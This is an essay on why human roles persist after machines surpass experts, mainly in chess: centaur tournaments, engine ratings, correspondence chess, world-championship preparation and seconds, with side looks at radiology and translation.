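# Which Human Roles Persist After Machines Become Better, and Why

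## What it means for a machine to be better and for a human role to remain

Since the 1990s, computers have come to match or beat human experts at the central task of several skilled occupations. They choose better moves than any grandmaster at chess or any professional at Go, win at poker, find disease in medical images, and translate. They reached this level in mathematics in 2026. The people who did this work have fared very differently. Chess professionals still play for titles and prize money. Radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the United States in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Many translators now correct machine drafts instead of writing their own. Some work disappears. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the example of solving large systems of equations, which people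 are likely to stop doing once an algorithm does it better. Yet people played more than a billion games of chess online in 2019, well over a decade after programs had overtaken every human player.

Knowing that a machine is better does not tell us whether a person will still have something to do, partly because "better" and "remain" each cover several different situations.

### Tasks, roles and jobs

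A task is one piece of work with an output, such as reading one mammogram, translating one contract or choosing one move. A role is a function that someone fills, such as adviser, referee or signatory. A job combines several roles under one salary. According to a summary of a talk by the economist Luis Garicano at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, a radiologist reads scans but also talks to patients, consults with surgeons and decides the hard cases. A machine that reads scans well has taken over a task, but not necessarily a role, let alone the job.

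Counting by task and counting by job produce very different totals. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reviews estimates of both. In one, 80% of American workers hold jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. An older estimate, based on the mix of tasks within each occupation, put the share at high risk of automation at only 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both can be true because a job can remain largely unchanged when a tenth of its tasks change.

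The set of tasks that makes up a job also changes. Employers group tasks into jobs by weighing the gains from specialization against the cost of coordinating more people. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) points to recent theory in which AI can split and regroup jobs without fully automating any task. Job titles are therefore weak evidence about who still does what. In a theoretical model, Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) finds that a top job can survive while the less expert role that used to perform the automated task disappears. Counting only senior workers would miss that loss, so it is better to track roles than jobs.

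Economists distinguish two effects a machine can have on workers. Substitution means that the machine does a task in a person's place. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe a resulting displacement effect, in which capital takes over tasks that labor used to perform and labor's share of the value produced falls. Complementarity means that the machine's work makes the person's remaining work more valuable. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains one way this can happen using Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which a product depends on several essential activities and one weak link lowers the value of the whole. The same program can have both effects. If it takes over a radiologist's routine triage, the radiologist has more time for diagnoses that combine many findings, and in the O-ring model, better work on that step raises the value of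 all the others.

Autor, Levy and Murnane's well-known rule of thumb that automation substitutes for routine tasks and complements non-routine ones does not help much here. Few people would have called reading a mammogram or choosing a chess move routine before machines did it well. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) looks instead at how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job, which at least allows for different outcomes for radiologists and translators.

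### Three degrees of superiority

Machine superiority means that a machine does a field's central task better than the best humans. The claim is incomplete without a measure of performance and the conditions of the comparison, which can make it modest or enormous.

A machine is better in the weakest sense when it outperforms humans on a test of a role's central task. Radiology was at this point in 2025, according to Works in Progress. Models beat humans on benchmarks, which are standardized sets of cases with known answers, but struggled to perform as well in hospitals. Most could diagnose only abnormalities that were common in their training data.

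Saying that a machine is better at a whole job is a much larger claim than saying it does better on a test, because it covers performance under working conditions and tasks the test left out. Radiologists, for example, spend a minority of their time on diagnosis, so even a machine that read scans flawlessly would leave most of their work unchanged, at least until someone built machines for the rest or reorganized the work.

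Lastly, the machine may be so much better that human help adds nothing. To test this, we compare the machine alone with a person who works with it and can overrule it, rather than with a person working alone. If the pair does no better than the machine, the person adds nothing to the result or makes it worse. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, describes how chess reached this point. Humans were best for most of history, the computer Deep Blue beat the best of them in the 1990s, for a while a good human with a good computer could beat either alone, and now the best computer wins. He expects other fact-based tasks to go the same way.

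These senses of "better" don't form a single scale, because human help can add nothing to a machine's performance on one narrow task even when the machine isn't better at the whole job. Human advice may not improve a chess engine's next move (an engine is a program that plays or analyses a game such as chess or Go), but no engine does the whole job of a chess professional, who also teaches, writes, plays for a national team and poses for photographs.

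With that in mind, the five older cases stand roughly as follows.

- In chess, engines choose moves better than any human, and human advice probably no longer improves their choices.
- In Go, programs passed the best professionals after 2016, and AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength purely by playing against itself.
- In poker, where players must also reckon with cards they cannot see, programs beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, one against one in 2017 and at six-player tables in 2019.
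- In radiology, models had outscored doctors on benchmarks by 2025 without matching that performance in hospitals.
- In translation, machines rival professionals for some languages and some kinds of text, and the verdict depends a good deal on who grades the work and how closely they read.

### The size of the gap in chess

Chess is unusual in having a scale on which to express how much better one player is than another. The Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised it, and Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula in its usual form. For a player whose opponent has a rating D points higher,

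expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. When the two ratings are equal, D is 0, 10^0 is 1, and the expected score is 1/2. If the opponent is rated 800 points higher, D/400 is 2, 10^2 is 100, and the expected score is 1/101. The weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games.

That point might be one win or two draws, and the formula does not distinguish them. Draws are more common among strong players. In 7.7 million rated games, Milvang found that the share of draws rose from 22% when the two players' ratings averaged 1800 to 40% when they averaged 2400.

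Games between humans with such large rating gaps are rare, but their results roughly match the calculation. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* looked at games with gaps of 700, 800 and 900 points and found that the stronger player typically scored between 98% and 100%. The conversion table in the International Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) rounds the expected scores to 1.0 for the stronger player and .00 for the weaker player for any gap above 735 points.

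Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the grandmaster title at 2500 and records a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, in May 2014. Carlsen still led the world list in December 2026, at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). TechSpot gives the leading engine, Stockfish, a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak. If the formula holds for that difference, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

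The inference does not work because of how ratings are calculated. After each game, a player's rating moves by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual score and the expected score, which depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would therefore change no prediction about games between engines. The zero point of a rating list is arbitrary, and two pools' scales can be aligned only through games between their members. FIDE's ratings come from games between registered human players, engine ratings come from games between engines, and the two groups now hardly ever meet in serious play.

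Elo ratings for chess engines can't be reliably compared with human ratings. Pohl (2026), who runs one of the independent test lists, chose 3905 as Stockfish 19's rating and measures other programs against it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since the programs became superhuman. Ratings also differ between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one ranking and 3829 in another, which cover different chess variants with shuffled starting positions. Estimates of how Carlsen would score against an engine are therefore untrustworthy. With his rating of 2804 and Pohl's 3905, the Elo formula gives him one point in about 570 games, and with TechSpot's figure for the engine it gives him one in about 130.

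Engine ratings compare engines with each other. When the developers of Stockfish report that version 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18, the figure describes how the two versions perform against each other. The claim that engines are better than humans needs other evidence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date definitive superhuman play to 2005 at the latest, and the release notes for Stockfish 18 describe the program as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. The developers have an interest in making that claim, but few, if any, grandmasters would dispute it.

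### Four roles to follow

Four human roles recur in these fields, under different names.

Preparation is the work someone does before the event that matters. A chess player, for example, spends the week before a tournament checking opening moves with an engine and memorizing the first ten or twenty.

Judgment under pressure means making a choice when time is short and no help is available. Once the opponent leaves the memorized line, the same player has to find a move alone with the clock running.

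Accountability means that a person or body must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. For example, a patient harmed by a missed tumor can sue the radiologist who signed the report.

Taste is judgment about which problems, works or solutions are worthwhile when there is no agreed way to score them. A mathematician uses it to decide which question is worth three years of work.

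Schneier would put the lasting human share mainly in the last two. He separates fact-based decisions, where people should want the most accurate tool, from judgment-based ones, where values conflict and there is no single right answer. The distinction is useful, but a question of taste can become one that software can score, and it may not be obvious beforehand which questions will. Chess players once judged openings such as the Ruy Lopez largely by experience and taste, according to TechSpot, but today anyone can run them through the same software and get the same numerical score.

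Across all four, roles also differ in whether it matters that a human fills them. People pay for some roles because of the output, whoever produces it. The person who solved equations by hand had such a role, and lost it. Other roles, such as world champion or accountable signatory, lose their purpose if a machine takes them. A program can't be an accountable signatory because it has no license to lose and no money to pay damages with.

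### Five explanations for persistence

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave an early list of reasons people stay involved after AI exceeds them: long periods of transition, regulations that require human oversight, and enjoyment. Garicano said in a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance that demand, regulation and a "humanness premium" can protect even a job made of clean, checkable tasks. Together with the ban on engines in competitive chess, these suggest five candidate reasons. Several may operate in one field at once, so they are hard to tell apart by studying a single field.

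1. Leftover human skill: people still do some part of the work better than the machine, and the role lasts as long as that part does.
2. Growing demand: the machine makes the service cheaper or faster, customers want more of it, and the extra volume keeps people busy with whatever the machine leaves over.
3. Law and liability: a statute, a regulator, an insurer or a court requires a human to decide, to sign or to pay.
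4. Preference for a human: customers or audiences want a person in the role even when they know a machine would produce a better result.
5. Rules that exclude machines: the activity's own rules forbid the machine to take part, as in tournament chess, where a player who consults an engine during a game is cheating.

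## Chess: does a human adviser still improve the engine's play?

If people keep a place in chess because they still do part of the work better than the machine, a person with an engine should beat the same engine playing alone. Chess players have tried this many times. In the tournaments of 2005–2008, human–engine teams (or centaurs), in which a human consults an engine and makes the final choice, generally came out ahead of engines playing alone. By 2014 their lead was small and depended on having the white pieces. Later evidence is mostly indirect, and the most informative comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and the best players now hardly ever beat each other.

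### The freestyle tournaments

In the 1990s Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat, promoted a form of chess in which both players consulted a computer during the game. Freestyle chess let entrants use any number of computers and human helpers, usually with an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move. The PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 on the internet server of the German firm ChessBase.

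Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, won the first freestyle chess tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final, although he also used computers and had help from a colleague rated above 2600.

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three candidate moves or fewer, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines, and they compared how two engines, Shredder and Fritz, rated the most promising ones. Stephen had also played hundreds of practice games against computers in the opening they used to beat Dobrov. By move 16 of that game, they had more time on the clock than at the start.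 On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that forced Dobrov to misplace his own queen.

*Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) lists the first seven champions and the advantages each had. Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, reported on the tournaments and also represented their sponsor.

| Tournament | Winner | Who played | Grandmaster or international master on the team |
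|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS | Cramton and Stephen, United States | No |
| 2 (2006) | Zorchamp | The owner of the PAL Group | No |
| 3 (2006) | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, and helpers | Yes |
| 4 (2006) | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, Czechia | Yes |
| 5 (2007) | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark, alone | No |
| 6 (2007) | Rajlich | Rajlich and helpers | Yes |
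| 7 (2007) | Ibermax | Anson Williams and helpers, England | No |

All seven winners had strong hardware, advanced knowledge of engines and a good opening book (a file of prepared moves that an engine plays without calculating). Nielsen, a mathematician rated 2163, said in ChessBase's *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (2006) that he had spent about a year making opening books.

Engines playing alone did well in the preliminary rounds. Four of them reached the final of the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Freestyle tournament* (2006). In the sixth tournament, an engine running on a 32-processor machine, entered as Mission Control, won the preliminary event outright but finished sixth of ten in the final.

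Mission Control's first game in that final shows how a team could beat an engine. An engine looks only a limited number of moves ahead, and nothing beyond that limit, called its horizon, affects its choice. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how the English team Flyingfatman steered Mission Control into a fashionable opening and then played a fairly new move that was not in its opening book. The engine kept playing fast. Three moves later the team began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves further on, which was still beyond the engine's horizon. Mission Control resigned soon after its search reached the sacrifice.

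The tournaments, however, never isolated what the humans added during play. Zorchamp ran Hydra, a machine with 64 processing units, which ChessBase (2008) called a considerable hardware advantage. In the sixth final, an international master playing as Klosterfrau tied for second place although he intervened in only two of his nine games, a result Nickel credits to his opening book and a lucky win on time. Much of the human contribution was therefore preparation, which an unattended engine could use just as well. From the seventh tournament on, the organisers barred automatic play, partly because engines kept crashing and losing their connections, which ended the direct comparison.

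### A narrower lead in 2014

Teams of humans and engines again faced engines playing alone in a 2014 tournament. Thirty entrants played each other once, and they could choose before every round whether to play as a team or leave the engine unattended. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between teams and unattended engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The teams won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. They scored 56%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The result is shaky, because two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least this wide in about one such sample in fourteen.

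The teams scored 65% with White, who moves first and so starts with a slight advantage, and 44% with Black. They had White in more than half the games, and averaging the two percentages to correct for that gives 54%. Nickel concluded that teams gained mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening and were barely superior without one. Against a private engine on very powerful hardware, they only broke even, with four wins, 22 draws and four losses.

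One game from the ninth round shows how a person could still help an engine, and how easily he could fail to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could either exchange queens or give a check that continued his attack. Several engines rated the check as roughly a draw, and he exchanged queens. The check would have won, thanks to a rook sacrifice that pays off only about ten moves later. In Nickel's tests on an ordinary four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes. But when Nickel entered the next few obvious moves by hand and let Stockfish calculate from there, it found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes trusted the engines' first evaluation, but a player who suspects that a line deserves attention can direct the engine's calculation to it in this way.

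Even this lead is hard to find three years later. After 12 rounds of a 2017 tournament, an entrant not labelled as a team led with 7.5 points, and the best labelled team had 7. The player who posted the table in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* warned that the labels might be wrong, so the result is weak evidence.

### Skill at chess and skill with engines

Cramton and Stephen's win could have been a fluke. To check whether ordinary chess skill mattered in these formats, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, 2023) followed the same 112 people through three kinds of tournament. Their data included 4,929 conventional games, 905 team games and 122 games of engine chess, in which people choose and tune the program beforehand but leave it alone during play.

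In conventional chess, a player rated one standard deviation (183 points) higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In the other two formats, the human's rating had almost no effect. More surprisingly, the engine's rating also had almost no effect, perhaps because nearly everyone could get a top engine cheaply or for free.

Past success in the computer formats predicted later success. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player a separate rating for results with engines. A player one standard deviation higher on this rating was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. Skill with engines had no detectable link to ordinary chess strength in team games and a weak negative link in engine chess. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners.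 Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994, the level of a decent club player.

Krakowski and colleagues conclude that engines replaced the old skill and created a new one that complements the machine. The first claim is convincing, but it is easy to read too much into the second, because the study compares people who use engines only with each other, never with the same engine playing alone. Even if everyone's interference did some harm, those who interfered least would do best and would seem skilled at working with machines. Better hardware could also be mistaken for skill, since the analysis adjusts for age, time limits and tournament format but not for processing power.

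Wins were also less common in engine games, 77% of which were drawn, compared with 54% of team games and 39% of conventional games.

### A team in simulation

A cleaner experiment would hold the hardware and the engine fixed and change only how the team chooses its moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) did this with programs in place of people. The "human" was Maia, a network trained on human games to predict people's moves. The version used is rated about 1900 and picks the same move as a human more than half the time. Its partner was Leela, a network trained only on games against itself. Neither program searched ahead through possible moves, and the first experiment used a weak Leela, roughly as strong as Maia.

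The team played as follows.

1. Maia and Leela each propose a move.
2. If they propose the same move, the team plays it.
3. If they differ, a third program, the manager, picks one of the two proposals. It cannot play a move of its own.
4. This continues to the end of the game against a fixed opponent, a version of Stockfish with its lookahead cut to the minimum.

Each team played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 starting positions once with each colour. Its score is the share of points it won. A team does better than its members only if it scores above 0.3995, the score Maia got playing alone.

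| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with an expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Team with an expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with an oracle | 0.799 |

The expert manager was a stronger Stockfish, which rated both proposals and chose the better one. Making it much stronger hardly helped. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, but no team managed by an expert scored above 0.501. This is probably because it rated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. It could choose a sharp move that needed an exact follow-up, and Maia and Leela would fail to find that follow-up.

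The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess and saw only the position, not the proposed moves. During training, whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played out the game from both moves and used the results to train the manager to choose the better partner for each position. It beat the expert, so knowing the partners mattered more here than knowing the best move. What the manager learned didn't reduce to a rule of thumb that a human adviser could use. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested features such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move. No single feature explained much, and a manager based on a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same partner.

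Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both managers still improved on Leela alone with the first version, the expert more than the trained one, but neither did with the second or third. The oracle produced large gains with all three, and Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as evidence of high potential for human and machine to do better together even when the machine is vastly superior.

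No human adviser could achieve that potential in a real game, because the oracle relies on a working copy of the opponent. Each time the partners disagree, it plays out the rest of the game once from each move, with the stronger partner choosing for the team and the copied opponent replying. It then goes back and takes the move that led to the better result. The oracle's score also doesn't show that Maia's moves were good in themselves. Any player who could try two moves, see how the game ended and take back the worse one would gain from having a second option, and some of that gain would come from happening on moves that this opponent answers badly. Pairing Leela with another engine, or with random legal moves, would show how much of the gain is specifically human.

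The oracle also rarely turned to the weaker partner. If the human has few good ideas and the team can't tell them from the bad ones until the game is over, the team may do best to ignore the human's knowledge, even when there is a great deal of it.

Unlike real teams, the simulation's manager couldn't ask for a deeper search, compare several engines or spend a week preparing an opening.

### Correspondence chess

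Those methods are most likely to work in correspondence chess, where a player may spend days or weeks on one move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the federation's 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who had the same software.

His example is an earlier game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, which followed a published opening manual for 20 moves. The manual then gave only one move for White, castling, which the engines of the time also rated highly because it leads to an ending in which White is a pawn ahead. But that ending is a draw, because each side has a queen and a bishop, the bishops move on squares of opposite colours, and Black can set up an unbreakable blockade on the dark squares. Edwards instead moved his rook to b5, an idea he had found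 before the game began. This leads to a similar ending with rooks in place of queens, which he judged to be winning for White. The win took another 56 moves, far more than the engines could search ahead.

This is the winner's own account, and engines gave some help with such discoveries. Edwards calls another of his new moves, from 2017, "human inspired and computer confirmed". Still, this is a clear case of a person correcting an engine's evaluation because he understood which endings could be won.

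Edwards thinks newer engines built on neural networks have removed most of these chances. The record of his own championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, supports his view. He won two games and drew 14. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from such cases, the final produced one ordinary win in 120 games. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, long before engines were useful, with 12 more wins than losses.

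In the same final, Edwards tried to beat Sergey Osipov by manoeuvring slowly behind fixed pawns, a kind of plan that engines handle poorly. He wanted to induce Osipov, who was playing Black, to advance one pawn step by step to a square where it would weaken Black's position. After about 40 moves, the pawn had gone halfway. Edwards believed he could force the next step, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would allow Osipov to claim a draw under the rules. He changed plans, and the game was drawn anyway.

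These draws may mean that the human has nothing left to add, or only that both sides play too well for any addition to change the result, since strong players have long believed that chess is a draw with correct play. The championship can't show which explanation is right, because no engine played without a human adviser. Organisers of engine tournaments start games from risky, unbalanced positions so that one side can win, and human-engine teams could play unattended engines from such positions too. Until they do, Schneier's view that the best computer now wins is a reasonable inference from how strong engines have become, but no recent match has shown it. Whether or not that view is right, a player who advises an engine has little chance of winning games that way.

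### Can the last word do harm?

One could argue that a human adviser can never make the team weaker than the engine alone, because he has the last word and can always play the engine's move.

The best score a team could achieve is at least as high as the engine's, because the human can always copy the engine's move. But the team's actual score depends on how the human chooses. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's first experiment, a manager that picked at random between the two proposals scored less than Maia alone, though it could have taken Maia's move every time. A human who departs from the engine's choices improves the team's results only if the good departures outweigh the bad ones.

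Copying the engine's moves by hand also has disadvantages. Nickel points out that an unattended engine replies immediately, saves the 15 seconds it gets for each move and keeps calculating while its opponent thinks. A human operator loses some of that time and occasionally enters the wrong move. The lost time doesn't matter in correspondence chess, but entry errors still do. Edwards won a game because his opponent, who also made the final decision on each move, made a clerical error that an engine connected directly to the server would have avoided.

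Teams often ran several engines that recommended different moves, and a single engine may switch to another move after another hour's calculation, as Houdini did in Nickel's test. Someone has to decide which program to follow and when to stop it. When an engine plays alone, people make those decisions before the game by picking the program, setting its parameters and writing its opening book.

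## Chess: why players, seconds and arbiters remain

Players may not consult an engine during a world championship game, so the title still depends on what two people can do on their own. In the 2026 match, which began on 24 November near Geneva, Gukesh Dommaraju of India is defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Both were 20 when it began. They play up to 14 games, and the first to reach 7.5 points wins. After the tenth game, on 6 December, Sindarov led 6–4 with two wins and eight draws, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026).

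### What seconds do when everyone has an engine

A second is a strong player who helps another prepare before and between games. Nodirbek Abdusattorov, Sindarov's friend and compatriot, said he would spend a week helping Sindarov before the match, according to World Chess' *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026). ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) indicates that Sindarov had other helpers too. Players often keep their seconds' names secret, and there is no confirmed public list of Gukesh's team for 2026.

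Gukesh's 2024 team, which helped him take the title from Ding Liren, is much better documented. Shah (2024) interviewed the head coach, Grzegorz Gajewski, in *Grzegorz Gajewski shares insights on Gukesh's World Championship victory*. Radoslaw Wojtaszek gave the analysis its structure. Pentala Harikrishna had a feel for where the pieces belong, which Gukesh still needed to develop. Vincent Keymer supplied opening ideas, including the rook move in the seventh game that Shah considers the best novelty of the match. The seconds worked in Spain while Gajewski was with Gukesh in Singapore, seven hours ahead, so he could go through their work when he woke up.

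All top players have very strong engines, though not identical ones. *Diversifying AI* (2023) quotes the grandmaster Anish Giri as saying that they use cloud engines rather than the free ones. But an engine only evaluates the positions someone gives it, and there are far too many to learn. Gajewski gives the example of a quiet pawn move Gukesh played in the eleventh game of 2024. Black had about eight reasonable replies, and about eight more after White's answer to each. That makes about 64 positions after two replies and about 4,000 after four. An engine can evaluate them all, but no player can memorise them, so the seconds have to guess which replies this opponent will choose.

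Seconds also look for positions that the opponent dislikes. DT Next quotes the grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran advising Gukesh to study Sindarov's games and list the places where he shows slight discomfort. In 2024, Gajewski thought that Ding's team had chosen a dull position for the second game because Gukesh had recently lost a similar game. These guesses can be badly wrong. Gukesh's team expected Ding to play his usual openings, but he began the match with the French Defence, which wasted much of their work.

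A correct guess doesn't help if the player can't remember the analysis. In the fifth game of the 2024 match, Gukesh forgot the one prepared move that might have given him an advantage. Gajewski therefore tries to teach ideas instead of sequences of moves. He had discussed one idea with Gukesh several times, which was to put a white pawn on f3 to block Black's bishop on b7, and Gukesh used it in the thirteenth game.

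Players keep their opening files secret, which is further evidence that the files contain more than engine output. In April 2026 an online account linked to Sindarov briefly left some of his files public. He said they were out of date, but Reuters' *Chess-Leaked files linked to Candidates leader Sindarov spark debate* (2026) notes that such a leak can undo months of work. Rivals could reproduce the evaluations themselves, but without a leak they couldn't know which lines he had chosen to study.

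### Why a slightly worse move can be the better choice

An engine evaluates a position as if both sides will go on to play well. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that such evaluations often have limited practical value for human players, who would have to find a precise sequence of moves to benefit from them. A player can therefore benefit from choosing a move that is a little worse than the best one but hard to answer without preparation.

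Suppose that p is the probability that the opponent finds the best reply. Then

expected score = p × (score after the best reply) + (1 − p) × (score after a worse reply)

In an invented example, the normal move gives an expected score of 0.50, while the surprise gives 0.45 if the opponent answers correctly and 0.65 if he doesn't. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.6, the surprise is worth 0.53, and it is the better choice as long as that probability is below 0.75. Once the opponent's team has looked the move up, the probability is close to 1 and the surprise is worth about 0.45.

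Magnus Carlsen reasoned in much the same way in 2022 about a strange pawn advance that Fabiano Caruana had played against Ian Nepomniachtchi. He said the move might not be objectively good but probably had a decent expected value, because nobody would have looked at it (McGourty, 2022). He didn't expect Caruana to play it again.

Both players did something similar in the tenth game in Geneva. Gukesh's eighth move was new in master play, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026). Sindarov answered with an odd move, apparently to avoid Gukesh's preparation, and Gukesh then thought for more than twenty minutes. Surprises can also hurt the player who uses them. Gajewski says that Gukesh sometimes reached positions in 2024 that he didn't understand well, and Gukesh lost the twelfth game from one of them.

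Estimating p takes knowledge of people, but humans won't necessarily keep doing all of it. A program like Maia, which predicts human moves, could be trained on one grandmaster's games and do some of the estimating. Those games are a small sample, though, and the grandmaster changes his openings to make his past games a poor guide.

### The move missing from Nakamura's file

Sindarov qualified for the match by winning the Candidates tournament in Cyprus in April 2026. In the fifth round he beat Hikaru Nakamura, who had sacrificed two pawns in an opening both players knew. After Sindarov castled on move 12, Nakamura thought for 67 minutes and 44 seconds and chose the wrong move.

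Nakamura blamed his helpers on his stream that day. Firstpost's *Hikaru Nakamura loses cool on trainers after Sindarov blows him away* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I had a file and it didn't have the move castles." He called castling "such a human move". He added that he was blaming a second ranked around the top 20 in the world, not his regular second, Kris Littlejohn.

There is only poor evidence that the engine overlooked a move any person would consider. *Chess 2026 Candidates First Half Recap*, a blog post, says that the computer recommended castling, while Firstpost gives a different move as the recommended one. Either way, an engine would have evaluated castling as soon as someone entered it. The Spectator's *Candidates Tournament* (2026) describes castling as natural and hardly inferior, and suggests that Nakamura had prepared for two alternatives that other players had already tried.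 His team seems to have failed at deciding what to check, which people still have to do when they use an engine.

According to ChessBase (2026), Caruana held Nakamura himself responsible, because a player should test the lines in his file and not just click through them. Sindarov, by contrast, told FIDE that he had used the rest day before the game to check this gambit thoroughly (*Sindarov Shines, Caruana Keeps Pace; Drama Builds in Women’s Candidates*, 2026).

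### Playing against the clock

Once their preparation runs out, the players have to find moves on their own. Each has two hours for the first 40 moves, then another 30 minutes with 30 seconds added per move, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026).

Gukesh lost the fifth game after offering a queen exchange that led to a losing endgame. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls the offer the first major mistake of the match. The next day Sindarov surprised him in the opening and gave up a rook for a knight on move 13. Gukesh thought for a long time, later ran low on the clock and lost again. The news agency IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) points out that Sindarov's play was not perfect either. In the tenth game Gukesh found a fine sacrifice, but on move 25 he missed a pawn move that would have given him his largest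 advantage of the match.

Teams train for time pressure and fatigue, and try to make both worse for the opponent. Before the 2024 match, Gukesh played about 300 fast online games against the grandmaster Jan-Krzysztof Duda, partly to get used to having only a few minutes left. During the match, he kept playing in level positions because his team believed he was fitter than Ding. In the last game, Ding had a safe position and wanted a draw, but he moved a rook to a square that let Gukesh force a winning exchange of pieces. Gukesh's trainer, Gajewski, attributes the blunder partly to exhaustion, but he is judging his own plan, and one mistake isn't enough to show that it worked.

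These errors decide games. Edwards's correspondence championship, with engines allowed, produced one ordinary win in 120 games. Geneva had two in the first ten.

Engines also make the errors visible to the audience. The official broadcast shows estimates of each side's winning chances, time use and a move predictor, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). A viewer can therefore know that a winning move exists when the player doesn't know to look for one. When the sacrifice became possible in the tenth game, spectators waited about twenty minutes to see whether Gukesh would dare to play it, and there was suspense only because he couldn't look up the answer.

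### What players learned from chess computers

Engines have changed how people learn chess, and the best evidence comes from the period before they were superhuman. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they were practically unavailable until 1989. If the machines helped, Western players should have pulled ahead between those dates and Soviet players should have caught up afterwards.

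The data cover over 20,000 players and half a million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Before 1977, there was no systematic difference in trend between Western players and players elsewhere. Western players then improved relative to the others while only the West had the machines, and the two groups converged after 1989. On average, access raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. By the Elo formula, that raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

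The effect is small, but it is an average over everyone in a region, including those who never used a chess computer. Other things also changed in 1989, such as Soviet players' freedom to travel to tournaments. However, Western players improved more with White than with Black, which makes the computers a more convincing cause. Early models always opened the same way with White, so their owners usually took White themselves.

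The gains went to players weaker than the best computers then on sale, since stronger players learned little from machines they could beat. Players with few chess events nearby also gained more. For them, the computer replaced human training partners who were hard to find. People with access to a chess computer also entered fewer tournaments, probably because they no longer needed them for practice. Machines therefore took over some of the work of human sparring partners long before engines could beat the world champion.

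Computers have not entirely replaced human training partners. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to computers were worse at punishing an opponent's blunders, presumably because computers rarely make the kind of blunders humans make. That may be one reason why a player with the best engines in the world still wants to play 300 games against Duda.

### Keeping engines out

A chess game is no longer a fair contest if one player uses an engine. FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid players to use outside advice during a game or to carry electronic devices without approval from the arbiter, the official who applies the rules. A player found with a phone normally loses the game. Arbiters can inspect bags and clothing, and organisers add measures such as metal detectors and delayed broadcasts.

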